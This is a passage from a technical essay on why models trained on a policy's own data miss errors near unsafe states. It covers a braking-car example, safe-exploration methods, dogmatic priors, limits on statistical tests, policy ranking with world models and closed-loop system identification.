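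In *WorldFailBench* (October 2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested seven world models as substitutes for real trials of robot policies. They ran the same policies in the world models and in a reference environment, then compared the failures. In one set of simulated tasks, they looked for small changes to the scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy much less successful. The world models understated the change in success rate in 95.2% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that learned models can miss failures just outside the conditions where a policy works. But the policies were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's errors would keep an agent from collecting the data that would correct them.

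The agent in *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write down the rules of an unfamiliar game and turn them into a program, which must reproduce every recorded observation exactly. Zhao, Yu and colleagues point out that many programs can pass this test. If every wall so far has been in column 7, the rules "boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" fit the data equally well but make different predictions when a wall appears somewhere else.

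The agent completed all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must discover the rules for themselves, and used 44% as many actions as humans did. So a model that has passed only this test can be good enough to win. But the agent may have missed even shorter solutions, and its score wouldn't reflect this because it was already at the maximum. These games also make one kind of trap easier to escape, because failing to find a route to the goal in its model gives the agent a reason to explore. An agent that already has a working route, such as the one through door C, lacks that reason.

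Zhao and colleagues recognize that an agent relying on one model may avoid the evidence that would refute that model. So they also built a version that keeps several models consistent with the same history and picks one at random for each round of planning. In the maze with three doors, one model might predict that B is locked and another that it is open. The agent would push on B the first time it planned with the second model, and finding it open would rule out the first. This works only if at least one of the models predicts that B is open.

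## Why cautious policies do not test their model near unsafe states

The agent that avoided door B lost only two moves per episode. A policy that avoids danger can have the same gap in its data, and there the gap can undermine the case for believing that the policy is safe. Engineers often argue for safety from a model. They show that, if the model is right, the system never reaches a dangerous state or can always recover before it does. The worry about such arguments has four steps:

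1. A cautious policy keeps away from states and actions that its model predicts are dangerous.
2. Its closed-loop data therefore contain few or no observations of them.
3. This makes the model's predictions about them the least tested ones it has.
4. The safety argument depends on those predictions, because they determine where danger begins and whether an emergency maneuver would work.

### A car that never brakes hard

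A driverless car has only ever pressed its brake pedal up to 30% of the way and decelerated at up to 3 m/s². In all its data, pressing the pedal another 10% adds 1 m/s² of deceleration, so its model predicts 10 m/s² at full pedal. But the tires can't deliver more than 6 m/s², so pressing the pedal beyond 60% adds nothing.

A car moving at speed v with a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. From 20 m/s, the model and the truth compare as follows:

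| Pedal | Predicted deceleration (m/s²) | True deceleration (m/s²) | Predicted stop (m) | True stop (m) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 3 | 3 | 67 | 67 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | 33 | 33 |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 25 | 33 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 33 |

Suppose the car's sensors always detect an obstacle while it is still at least 25 m away, and its engineers want to prove that the car can always stop in time from 20 m/s. In the model, the car stops with 5 m to spare, so the proof is valid. On the road, it would still be moving at 10 m/s when it reached the obstacle.

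All the car's driving data fit the model, and more miles of gentle braking wouldn't change that. Rechecking the proof wouldn't help either, since its logic is correct and the error is in a premise about the brakes.

### Testing the steps

The argument applies only to data the policy itself generates. The car's makers could brake hard on an empty test track, where a long stop harms nobody. They could also infer from physics that tires have limited grip. An untested prediction may be right, but the car's own driving records can't confirm it.

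A safety argument can also avoid relying on untested predictions. If the car always drove slowly enough to stop within 25 m by braking gently, its safety would depend only on braking it has done many times. This would limit it to 12 m/s, although braking at the tires' true limit would stop it within the same distance from 17 m/s. The model predicts that it could stop in that distance from 22 m/s.

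Disturbances sometimes push a system into states its policy avoids, but they reveal an error in the model only if the action the policy then takes has different results in the model and in reality. For example, gentle braking would show that tire grip has a limit on ice, where the tires might manage only 2 m/s², but not on a wet road, where the limit is 4 m/s².

Emergencies on a dry road may reveal the error too late. Suppose the car brakes only as hard as its model indicates is necessary. If an obstacle appears 50 m ahead, the car needs 4 m/s², presses the pedal 40% of the way, and stops as predicted. The error appears only when it needs more than 6 m/s². From 20 m/s, that means an obstacle less than 33 m away, and in every such case the car hits it. Pressing the pedal all the way in every emergency would be a safer way to find out. The car would stop 17 m short of the obstacle at 50 m instead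 of the predicted 30 m, and nobody would be hurt. (Emergencies may also be so rare that the error takes a very long time to appear.)

A simulation by Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, gives some idea of how much knowledge caution costs. A simulated vehicle had to stay inside a square despite random disturbances, which were strongest in one part of it. The learner tried different steering instructions and estimated how likely each was to keep the vehicle inside. It could try an instruction only if the estimated risks of leaving the square and of failing to return near the start were both below a threshold. After 1,000 rounds, the researchers compared its predictions with the true probabilities for instructions from the whole range:

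| Highest risk allowed | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

Stricter limits left the learner with a much worse model overall. But far from its data, this kind of estimator predicts a near-zero probability of staying safe. It therefore probably made most of its errors by rating safe instructions as unsafe, whereas the car's model makes the opposite mistake.

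### False alarms and false assurances

A *false alarm* is a prediction of danger where there is none. If the car's model predicted only 4 m/s² at full pedal, the car would drive at 14 m/s when 17 m/s would be safe. It would lose time on every trip, and as long as it braked gently, it would collect no data that could correct the model. The same kind of pessimism kept the driver off route B.

A *false assurance* is a prediction that something dangerous is safe. In the earlier examples, agents who overrated an action tried it and learned they were wrong. Many false assurances are corrected the same way, though the agent may have to suffer an accident to learn of the danger. A false assurance about a backup plan can persist because the policy can rely on the plan without ever carrying it out. For example, a car that follows the rule "never drive faster than you could stop" chooses its speed based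 on its predicted emergency stop, but following the rule produces no data about emergency stops.

As long as no emergency occurs, the car's model can correctly predict everything that happens on its trips. If emergencies occur with some small probability, the model and policy are not strictly a self-confirming equilibrium, because the data will eventually contradict the model, though the first contradiction may come from a collision.

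The same problem affects a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if the action could lead to danger. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) considers filters trained on a fixed set of records. Such a filter must also keep the system out of unfamiliar states, where the filter may be unable to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. As a result, it blocks some safe actions along with unsafe ones it might otherwise have approved.

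*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a system that keeps learning. Its filter avoids both failures and regions where the model is very uncertain, and it becomes less restrictive as new data reduce the uncertainty. On a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, the filter reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. The approach depends on the model being uncertain where its predictions are wrong. A straight line fitted to thousands of gentle stops could predict a deceleration of 10 m/s² at full pedal with a very small margin of error, because the usual margin assumes the relationship is linear.

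Another option is to deliberately seek out the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) calculate trajectories that only just avoid a violation and concentrate the filter's training data around them. In simulations and experiments with a racing car, this made learning faster and reduced failures. The calculation relies on equations of motion, though, so errors in those equations, such as a wrong tire limit, would put the boundary in the wrong place.

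### Working outward from what is already safe

Methods for *safe exploration* start from a small region that designers already know to be safe and enlarge it step by step. Since they can't collect data outside the region, they need an assumption that connects untried actions to tried ones. A common choice is *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how much the outcome can change for a given change in the state or action.

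Suppose the car's engineers know that each percentage point of pedal changes the deceleration by at most 0.1 m/s². The car has measured 3 m/s² at 30% pedal, so the deceleration at 40% must be between 2 and 4 m/s². At full pedal it could be anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s². A method that plans for the worst case would assume that full pedal doesn't slow the car at all, and the engineers' proof would rightly fail.

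The car can now test 40% pedal wherever it has room to stop at 2 m/s², which takes 100 m from 20 m/s. It measures 4 m/s², so by the smoothness assumption it must get at least 3 m/s² at 50%. Seven tests, from 40% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, reveal the limit of 6 m/s². If the smoothness assumption is true, the car has learned what its brakes can do without ever depending on an untested prediction. If the brakes failed suddenly at 80%, the assumption would be false, and the earlier tests would not have shown it.

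When data are noisy, many methods use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each point a prediction and an uncertainty that typically grows with distance from the data. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses these predictions directly to decide which new states count as safe. With suitable settings, the set of states counted as safe expands approximately as a Lipschitz limit would allow.

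A learner that works outward in this way can't reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe one. Take a machine that runs safely below 1,000 revolutions per minute and above 1,500 but vibrates dangerously in between. Let m be the safety margin measured at some speed below 1,000, and let L be the most the margin can change per revolution per minute. The measurement then guarantees safety at every speed less than m/L away. If that range reached beyond 1,500, it would also include the dangerous speeds, and the guarantee would be false. So even a perfect measurement below 1,000 can't show that any speed above 1,500 is safe. The learner stops near 1,000, and its false alarm about speeds above 1,500 remains.

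### How far the safe zone can grow

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where this process ends. Its model maps each state-action pair to a set of possible next states. A *feasible zone* is a set of pairs from which the system can stay safe forever, whichever of those next states occurs.

The method alternates between computing the largest feasible zone that the model allows and observing what happens at every pair in that zone. These observations and the Lipschitz limit rule out some possible next states for pairs outside it, which may allow a larger zone. The process ends when the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the most precise that data from the zone can support.

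This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, except that the model's possibilities must always include the truth. The final zone can therefore leave out safe states but can't include dangerous ones.

That guarantee requires an initial model that includes the truth and a Lipschitz limit at least as large as the true one. The system must also be deterministic, the learner must be able to start it in any state, and the first zone can't be empty. Yang and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated tasks and had no safety violations:

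| Task | Rounds | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moving a mass along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Steering a unicycle around an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The paper gives two possible reasons for the pendulum result. Safe exploration may have been unable to reach the rest of the zone, or the algorithm may have failed to rule out enough impossible next states. Ruling out all of them is computationally very hard, so the algorithm uses a faster test that misses some.

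The results were also very sensitive to the assumed Lipschitz limit. For the moving mass, the true value was 1.73. With an assumed value of 1.9, the method still found the whole zone, but with 2.0 it found only about 1% of it. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and gradually lowering it until the method finds a reasonable zone, but not going below the true value, which is difficult if nobody knows it. They propose estimating it from data, but data from inside the zone may not show how abruptly the system changes outside. If the assumed value is too low, the method could label unsafe states as safe.

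### Learning without starting over

Many real systems are noisy and cannot be reset whenever learning requires it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such systems in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their agent tracks all the dynamics that are still plausible given its data. It follows a plan only if, under every one of them, the plan would keep the system within the safety constraints and return it to a known safe set.

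Among these plans, it looks for one that would visit a poorly understood state under at least one plausible version of the dynamics. The agent learns something whether or not the real system reaches that state. If the system follows the plan closely, the agent observes the state, and if the system departs from the plan, the agent must have passed through some other state that it didn't understand well.

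Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, the agent never violates the constraints and finishes exploring in finite time. By then it can recognize every safe policy that keeps a small distance from the constraints and is connected by a continuous path of such policies to those already known to be safe. They note that no method can find disconnected policies while following only safe ones.

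The proof assumes a known limit on how complicated the dynamics are, which plays a role similar to the Lipschitz limit. It also assumes bounded noise and a starting set in which the agent can remain and move around under any plausible dynamics. With more noise, the agent must stay farther from the constraints.

A second version of the method, SageDynX, learns only what its task requires. It compares the best reward that any plausible dynamics would allow with the reward it can count on, and stops exploring when the two are close. In simulations of a drone following a heart-shaped path and a car following a track, its total loss relative to an agent that knew the dynamics was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored before working on the task.

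### Starting from a cautious policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a policy that is safe but not very good, which might come from a simulator or from old records. Their method, SOOPER, lets a learning policy act but switches to the safe one before the risk becomes too high.

Risk here means expected total cost, which must stay within a budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the action would cost if the cautious policy took over afterwards. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it allows an action with an estimated future cost of 5 but not one with an estimated cost of 7. (The actual rule also discounts later costs.)

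The learning policy trains in a model where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. Its reward at that point is only a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn, so training favors better routes that don't trigger the takeover. The learning policy also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode and its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known limits, Gaussian noise and reliable estimates of uncertainty. It also assumes that the cautious policy has a low expected cost from every state, including states it would never enter on its own. This last assumption matters because the learning policy may take the system to such states before handing over control. The cautious policy is therefore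 a backup that could be wrongly assumed safe. Unlike the car's emergency stop, this backup is used during learning, and SOOPER adds the results to its data.

In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. Over five runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and satisfied the constraint throughout learning. These are strong results for a physical system. However, the software estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, and these estimates aren't guaranteed to meet the proof's requirement. The method also has to restart after each episode, and a limit on expected cost doesn't rule out an occasional bad outcome.

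### A prior that forbids every deviation

False alarms can persist even if the agent considers every possible environment and reasons perfectly. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical agent whose *prior* gives some initial probability to every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

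For any computable policy, however bad, Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI keep to that policy. They start with an ordinary mixture of environments and add one that behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, this environment gives zero reward forever, an outcome they call hell.

While the agent obeys, the hell environment is indistinguishable from the ordinary mixture, so the agent's belief in hell never weakens. Let rewards range from 0 to 1, and let ε be a small number that the designer of the prior chooses. The construction keeps the probability of hell at 1/(1 + ε), so a deviation has an expected value of at most

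ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

Following the policy is therefore the only optimal choice as long as the agent expects to earn more than ε from it. With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. If it expects 2% of the maximum reward from its policy, it will keep following it even if a different policy would earn the maximum. It deviates only if the reward it expects from its policy falls to 1% of the maximum or less.

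The true environment is among the agent's candidates and always keeps some probability, so the trap doesn't require a misspecified model class. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the theorem to further classes of environments. The theorem shows that perfect updating and a complete list of possibilities don't rule out the trap, but it uses a deliberately perverse prior and doesn't show that an ordinary one would have this effect. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration and optimism as possible remedies.

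### The danger of trying everything

More exploration can also be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every environment a computer could simulate. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent caught in an inescapable trap can meet the requirement by doing as well as any agent could in that trap.

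They prove that any such agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world would normally have ways to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

The proof reverses the dogmatic prior's trick. Suppose the agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again, despite endless further opportunities. Its data would be the same in an environment where the eleventh attempt leads to maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call heaven. Since the agent must eventually do well in that environment too, it can't stop after ten attempts or any other number.

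If a course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

The safe-exploration methods described above don't have to test such possibilities, because they assume that the dynamics are smooth and don't change. These assumptions rule out both a hell that begins with the slightest deviation and a heaven that appears on the eleventh attempt. However, the methods don't guarantee finding the best policy if reaching it requires passing through an unsafe region.

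Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor act. The rest of the time, it chooses the actions that look best given its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that it hands over control less and less often. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and agents designed to explore everything.

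The mentor must be trustworthy, since Mentee gives it control in the situations Mentee understands least. Mentee can improve on the mentor by making better use of what it has seen, but it may never discover a better course of action if the mentor doesn't try it.

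## What tests on a policy's own data can and cannot detect

Safe exploration and mentors both supply data that the current policy would not produce. Engineers often have to judge a model without such data, using only records of the system's normal operation. Some errors show up in those records quickly, some take a very long time, and some never appear.

### A limit on every test

A statistical test is a rule for deciding from the data whether to reject a model. Its *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it rejects a correct model, and its *power* is the probability that it rejects a wrong one.

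Suppose that a wrong model M is indistinguishable from the truth T under the policy p. Let R be the set of data records that would lead the test to reject M. Then

power = probability of R under Obs(p, T)
= probability of R under Obs(p, M)
= false-alarm rate.

The first line holds because T generates the data, the second because the two distributions are identical, and the third because M would generate the data if it were correct. So a test that rejects correct models 5% of the time also rejects the driver's wrong model of the two roads 5% of the time, however many trips she has recorded.

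The proof doesn't depend on how the test works, so it applies to a check on held-out records, a neural network trained to find errors, and an expert who knows only what is in the logs. The backwards heater example, where the likelihood ratio never changes, is a special case.

This limit applies only when the wrong model matches all the data the test uses. If the driver's phone also recorded traffic speeds on route B, a test could use those speeds to reject her model. Outside knowledge, such as the physics of tire grip in the braking example, can also help. The limit doesn't apply to the seller who underestimated price sensitivity, because none of her models matched her data exactly.

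### Watching forever

Collecting more data from the same policy does not get around the limit. Moreover, someone who recalculates an ordinary significance test after every observation will eventually reject even a correct model.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that avoid this problem by treating a test as a series of bets. A tester starts with $1. Before each observation, she bets on the outcome at the odds the model implies, and she reinvests whatever she wins. If the model is right, the odds are fair, so her expected fortune never exceeds $1, whatever her strategy and whenever she stops. Her fortune is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and has the same limit on its expected value.

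Jean Ville showed in 1939 that such a fortune has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. The tester can therefore check the fortune after every observation and reject the model as soon as the fortune reaches $100, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies this guarantee to monitoring a model already in use.

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't help find an off-path error. The tester's expected fortune depends only on the distribution of the data, which is the same under T as under M. Her expected fortune therefore stays at or below $1 in the real world too, and the chance that she rejects the wrong model is at most 1%, however long she watches.

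Knowing the truth wouldn't help the tester either. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, the bet that grows fastest on average is the likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. That ratio is 1 for every trip on route A, so her stake never grows. Even if she knew that B takes 20 minutes, no trip along A could settle a bet on it.

### Errors that the policy seldom meets

Noise and accidents take many real policies into unusual states now and then. The model is then no longer strictly indistinguishable from the truth, and a good test will reject it eventually. How long that takes depends on an identity that *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves for any learning agent, and *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) for tasks that come in episodes:

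expected log-likelihood ratio = Σ N(s, a) × D( T(· | s, a) ‖ M(· | s, a) ).

Here N(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s.

Suppose a single visit to some region would expose the model's error, but the policy enters that region only once in 100,000 episodes on average. The chance of no visit in n episodes is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. If each episode is a car trip, one car making ten trips a day would take 82 years to reach that number, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would take a month. If the policy never enters the region, adding more cars that run the same policy won't expose the error.

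If a policy runs for 300,000 episodes without visiting a state, an engineer can be 95% confident that it visits that state less than once in 100,000 episodes. But the record contains no evidence about what would happen if the policy did reach that state.

A single visit is often not enough. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. A prediction that is wrong by one standard deviation of Gaussian noise yields 0.5 nats per visit on average. If the policy meets this error once in 10,000 steps, evidence accumulates at 0.00005 nats per step. Odds of 100 to 1 require log 100, or about 4.6 nats, so they take roughly

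4.6 / 0.00005 ≈ 92,000 steps.

That is about nine visits on average, and by chance they can take longer to arrive. Even if each visit gave exactly 0.5 nats, ten visits would be needed, and it would take about 157,000 steps to have a 95% chance of getting them.

No cleverer test can do much better. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) shows that when the permitted false-alarm rate α is small, a test that can run until it rejects needs at least about log(1/α) divided by the evidence per step. For tests with a fixed amount of data, there is the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) uses to limit what any learner can achieve. It implies that

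false-alarm rate + probability of missing the error ≥ ½ exp(−total expected evidence).

To bring both of these down to 5%, a test needs at least 1.6 nats, or about 32,000 steps in this example.

These figures assume that the tester knows which error to look for. Otherwise she can divide her initial dollar among many possible errors, a method that Ramdas and colleagues trace back to Ville. If she puts a thousandth of it on the right one, that bet has to grow 100,000-fold instead of 100-fold. A cruder test simply checks whether the average squared prediction error over all steps is larger than the model implies. The difference is enormous:

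| Test | Typical number of steps needed |
|---|---:|
| Likelihood ratio for this particular error | 92,000 |
| Dollar divided equally among 1,000 possible errors | 230,000 |
| Average squared prediction error over all steps | 1.1 billion |

At the last figure, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has an even chance of rejecting the model. The average does badly because noise in the other 9,999 steps hides the error, though checking the right step in the same record would reveal it.

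### What a passed test supports

Passing a test is good evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed. Such a pass supports the model's predictions about the policy that produced the data, in the environment where it ran. The driver can rely on her forecast for tomorrow's trip along A, but she can't conclude from the same record that A is the better road, because that also depends on a prediction about B.

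To see exactly what carries over to another policy, let V(q, T) be the true discounted return of a policy q and V(q, M) the return that the model predicts. Let f_q(s, a) be the share of discounted time that q really spends taking action a in state s. Finally, let b_q(s, a) be the model's one-step error there, which is its error about the reward plus its discounted error about the value of the next state. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, start from the standard identity

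V(q, T) − V(q, M) = Σ f_q(s, a) b_q(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The engineer's data come from p, not q, so they show the average size of b_q weighted by f_p. Let C be the largest value of f_q(s, a) / f_p(s, a) for any state and action. Since f_q is never more than C times f_p,

|V(q, T) − V(q, M)| ≤ C × Σ f_p(s, a) |b_q(s, a)| / (1 − γ).

The bound can be exact. For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards range from 0 to 1, so the highest possible return is 100. The model predicts a reward of 1 in one region where the true reward is 0, and is right about everything else. If p spends 1 step in 10,000 there, the model's average error is 0.0001 and it overestimates p's return by only 0.01. A new policy that spends 1 step in 10 there has a C of at least 1,000, and the model overestimates its return by 10.

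If p never enters the region, C is infinite and gives no bound. The same is true of Schaab and Scheidegger's ratio of test to training frequencies. The driver has zero error about A, and no finite multiple of zero can bound her 25-minute error about B.

The bound is also hard to use because C depends on where q would actually go, and before q has run, the engineer can only predict that using the model. Keeping q's action probabilities close to p's, as DeepSPI is designed to do, limits C without relying on the model, but small differences compound over many steps. If q can make each action at most 10% more likely than p does, q could still be about 117 times as likely as p to reach a given situation after 50 steps.

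### Ranking policies with an inaccurate model

Choosing between policies may require a less accurate model than predicting their returns. If a model underestimates every policy's return by the same amount, it still ranks the policies correctly. Ariq and Ahmad make this precise by subtracting the identity for one policy from the identity for another. The error in the predicted difference in returns is then the difference between the two policies' average one-step errors, so any error common to both cancels.

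Without such cancellation, even a tiny error can reverse a ranking. In a construction from *Dual-Frontier* (2026), one action succeeds half the time and a second succeeds slightly less often. The model is right about the first but predicts that the second succeeds slightly more than half the time. If, for illustration, the second action's true rate is 49% and the model predicts 51%, the model picks the wrong action. This lowers the success rate by only one percentage point, and about 5,800 trials of the second action would typically give odds of 100 to 1 against the model.

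Ariq and Ahmad tested how well a learned world model preserves the ranking of policies in two simulated tasks, one with a running "cheetah" and one with a two-legged walker. For each task, they took 45 policies from three learning algorithms at various stages of training. They fitted a world model to 500,000 transitions and compared its predicted returns with the returns from 50 episodes per policy in the original simulator. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker, so about 2% and 10% of pairs were in the wrong order.

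Some of this success came from errors cancelling out. The error in the predicted difference between two policies from the same training run was 67% of their combined errors for the cheetah, and only 11% for the walker.

A model can rank the candidate policies well overall and still put a poor one first. This risk can grow with the number of candidates, because a longer list is more likely to include a policy that the model greatly overrates. When the list for the walker grew from 8 candidates to 32, the average shortfall of the chosen policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalized scale. For the cheetah, the shortfall was tiny with 8 candidates and even smaller with 32.

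Ariq and Ahmad also asked how many real trials, or *audits*, it takes to confirm a choice. Their method uses the model to decide which policies to compare, but eliminates a policy only when real outcomes show with high confidence that another is better. With eight audits per comparison, it could certify 13.2% of its decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker.

The method's margin of error explains most of this. The margin has to hold for all pairs and all stopping points at once, and the method assumes only that the model's error in a comparison has a known maximum. With 32 candidates, eight audits and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin 1.78 times that maximum, so the audits certify nothing beyond what the maximum already does. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the maximum would take about 3,800 audits per pair. The intervals contained the true difference more than 99.7% of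 the time, which also suggests that a less conservative method could certify more.

When both policies started from the same initial state, the correlation between the model's errors about them was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.09 for the walker, because different policies soon reach different states even from the same start. The researchers had hoped the errors would be similar enough to cancel in each trial, so that a few audited trials would be enough. Errors can cancel on average over many episodes even when they don't cancel in individual pairs of episodes.

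For the walker, the combined method chose better policies than real trials alone when each used only 16 or 32 real episodes, but real trials alone did better with 64. The researchers had set a target in advance of halving the number of real episodes needed, and the model did not meet it in either task.

The last test bears most directly on transfer to new policies. Ten policies per task were each trained for another 500 steps against the fixed model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, while the model predicted falls of only 5 and 17. One cheetah policy's real return fell from 329 to 150, while the model's prediction rose from 372 to 373. Two or four audits never detected the damage. Eight audits detected it in two thirds of cases for the cheetah and in none for the walker. So a model that ranks existing policies well can fail to predict a large drop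 in return when one of them is trained further.

Real trials can at least keep a bad world model from producing a false certificate. *AnyRank* (2026), another method that combines a world model with real trials, includes a robot task in which the correlation between simulated and real performance was only 0.18. AnyRank needed slightly more trials than a version that ignored the world model, but its conclusions remained valid.

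### Closed-loop data that do identify the system

With some controllers, the records of normal operation are enough to determine the whole system. Control engineers worked out the conditions for linear systems in the 1970s, and the heating example shows how they work. There the input was always u = kx, and the data revealed only the sum a + bk. These are the three systems that fit equally well when k was −0.5 and the sum was 0.4:

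| System | a | b | Sum a + bk at k = −0.5 | Effect of one extra unit of input | Sum a + bk at k = −0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Working heater | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Disconnected heater | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Heater wired backwards | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.22 |

The last two columns suggest two ways to tell them apart.

**An outside signal.** Suppose the input also contains a known signal r that doesn't depend on the temperature, such as the effect of a timer that changes the target at night. Then u = kx + r, and the next deviation is

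x′ = (a + bk)x + br + w.

The response to r gives b, and subtracting bk from the sum a + bk then gives a. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) proves that a sufficiently varied signal on every input identifies a linear system under any feedback.

The drawback of the signal is that it keeps the output from settling exactly on its target. *Adaptive Control* (2024) mentions adding it only when the output is far from the target, but that wouldn't help a controller whose wrong model happens to keep the output close.

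*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses a small probing signal at each step to be as informative as possible while keeping the expected disturbance within set limits. In simulations, the method identified the system accurately. It calculates the expected disturbance from its current estimate of the system, so an early error could also affect whether the actual disturbance stays within the limits.

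**Switching between controllers.** Running the heater with two different gains, k₁ and k₂, gives two sums, and

b = [(a + bk₁) − (a + bk₂)] / (k₁ − k₂).

If the sum rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when k changes from −0.5 to −0.2, b must be 0.3/0.3 = 1. Gustavsson and colleagues show that two suitably different controllers are enough to identify any linear system with one input and one output. Each must run for a lasting share of the time, which doesn't happen if an adaptive controller's gain settles down. The gains must also be well apart. If they differ by only 0.01 and each sum has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error of b is about 1.4. *A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control* (2024) gives guarantees for finite amounts of data, and warns that a controller that doesn't suit the system can make it unstable.

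**A sufficiently complex controller.** Even a single fixed controller can be enough if it responds to more than the current state. Let the input also depend on the previous deviation, so that uₜ = kxₜ + mxₜ₋₁. Then

xₜ₊₁ = (a + bk)xₜ + bm xₜ₋₁ + w.

The engineer can now estimate bm as well as a + bk from the data. She knows m, so she can work out b and then a. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derived exact conditions for a fixed linear controller with no outside signal. In the standard case, the controller must use at least as many past outputs, or at least as many past inputs, as the system's equation does. *Informative data* (Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković) later showed that an outside signal can make up for a simpler controller. The signal needs one more frequency for each step by which the controller falls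 short. The heater with u = kx falls short by one, so one frequency is enough.

An engineer who uses the wrong method can get a wrong model even from informative data. Forssell and Ljung (1999), in *Closed-loop identification revisited*, put the main methods into a common framework. An exercise in Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) shows how much the choice of method matters, using 10,000 measurements from a closed loop with an outside signal. A model with the right structure for the system but no description of the noise is very different from the true system, while one that also describes the noise is very close to it. Spectral analysis, another common method, shows a resonance that doesn't exist, with a small estimated uncertainty.

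Feedback does not always make an experiment less accurate. Gustavsson and colleagues analyze a simple system with a limit on how much its output may vary. The most informative experiment keeps a controller running and adds random noise to its input, or switches between two controllers that each run half the time. Except in a special case, experiments without feedback are less informative, because the controller removes variation that would otherwise count toward the limit.

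Relying on a complex controller alone also requires an assumption that its data can't test. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that the engineer must already know how many past values enter the system's own equation. Take the working heater, with a = 0.9 and b = 1, and a controller with k = −0.5 and m = 0.2. The closed loop is

xₜ₊₁ = 0.4xₜ + 0.2xₜ₋₁ + w.

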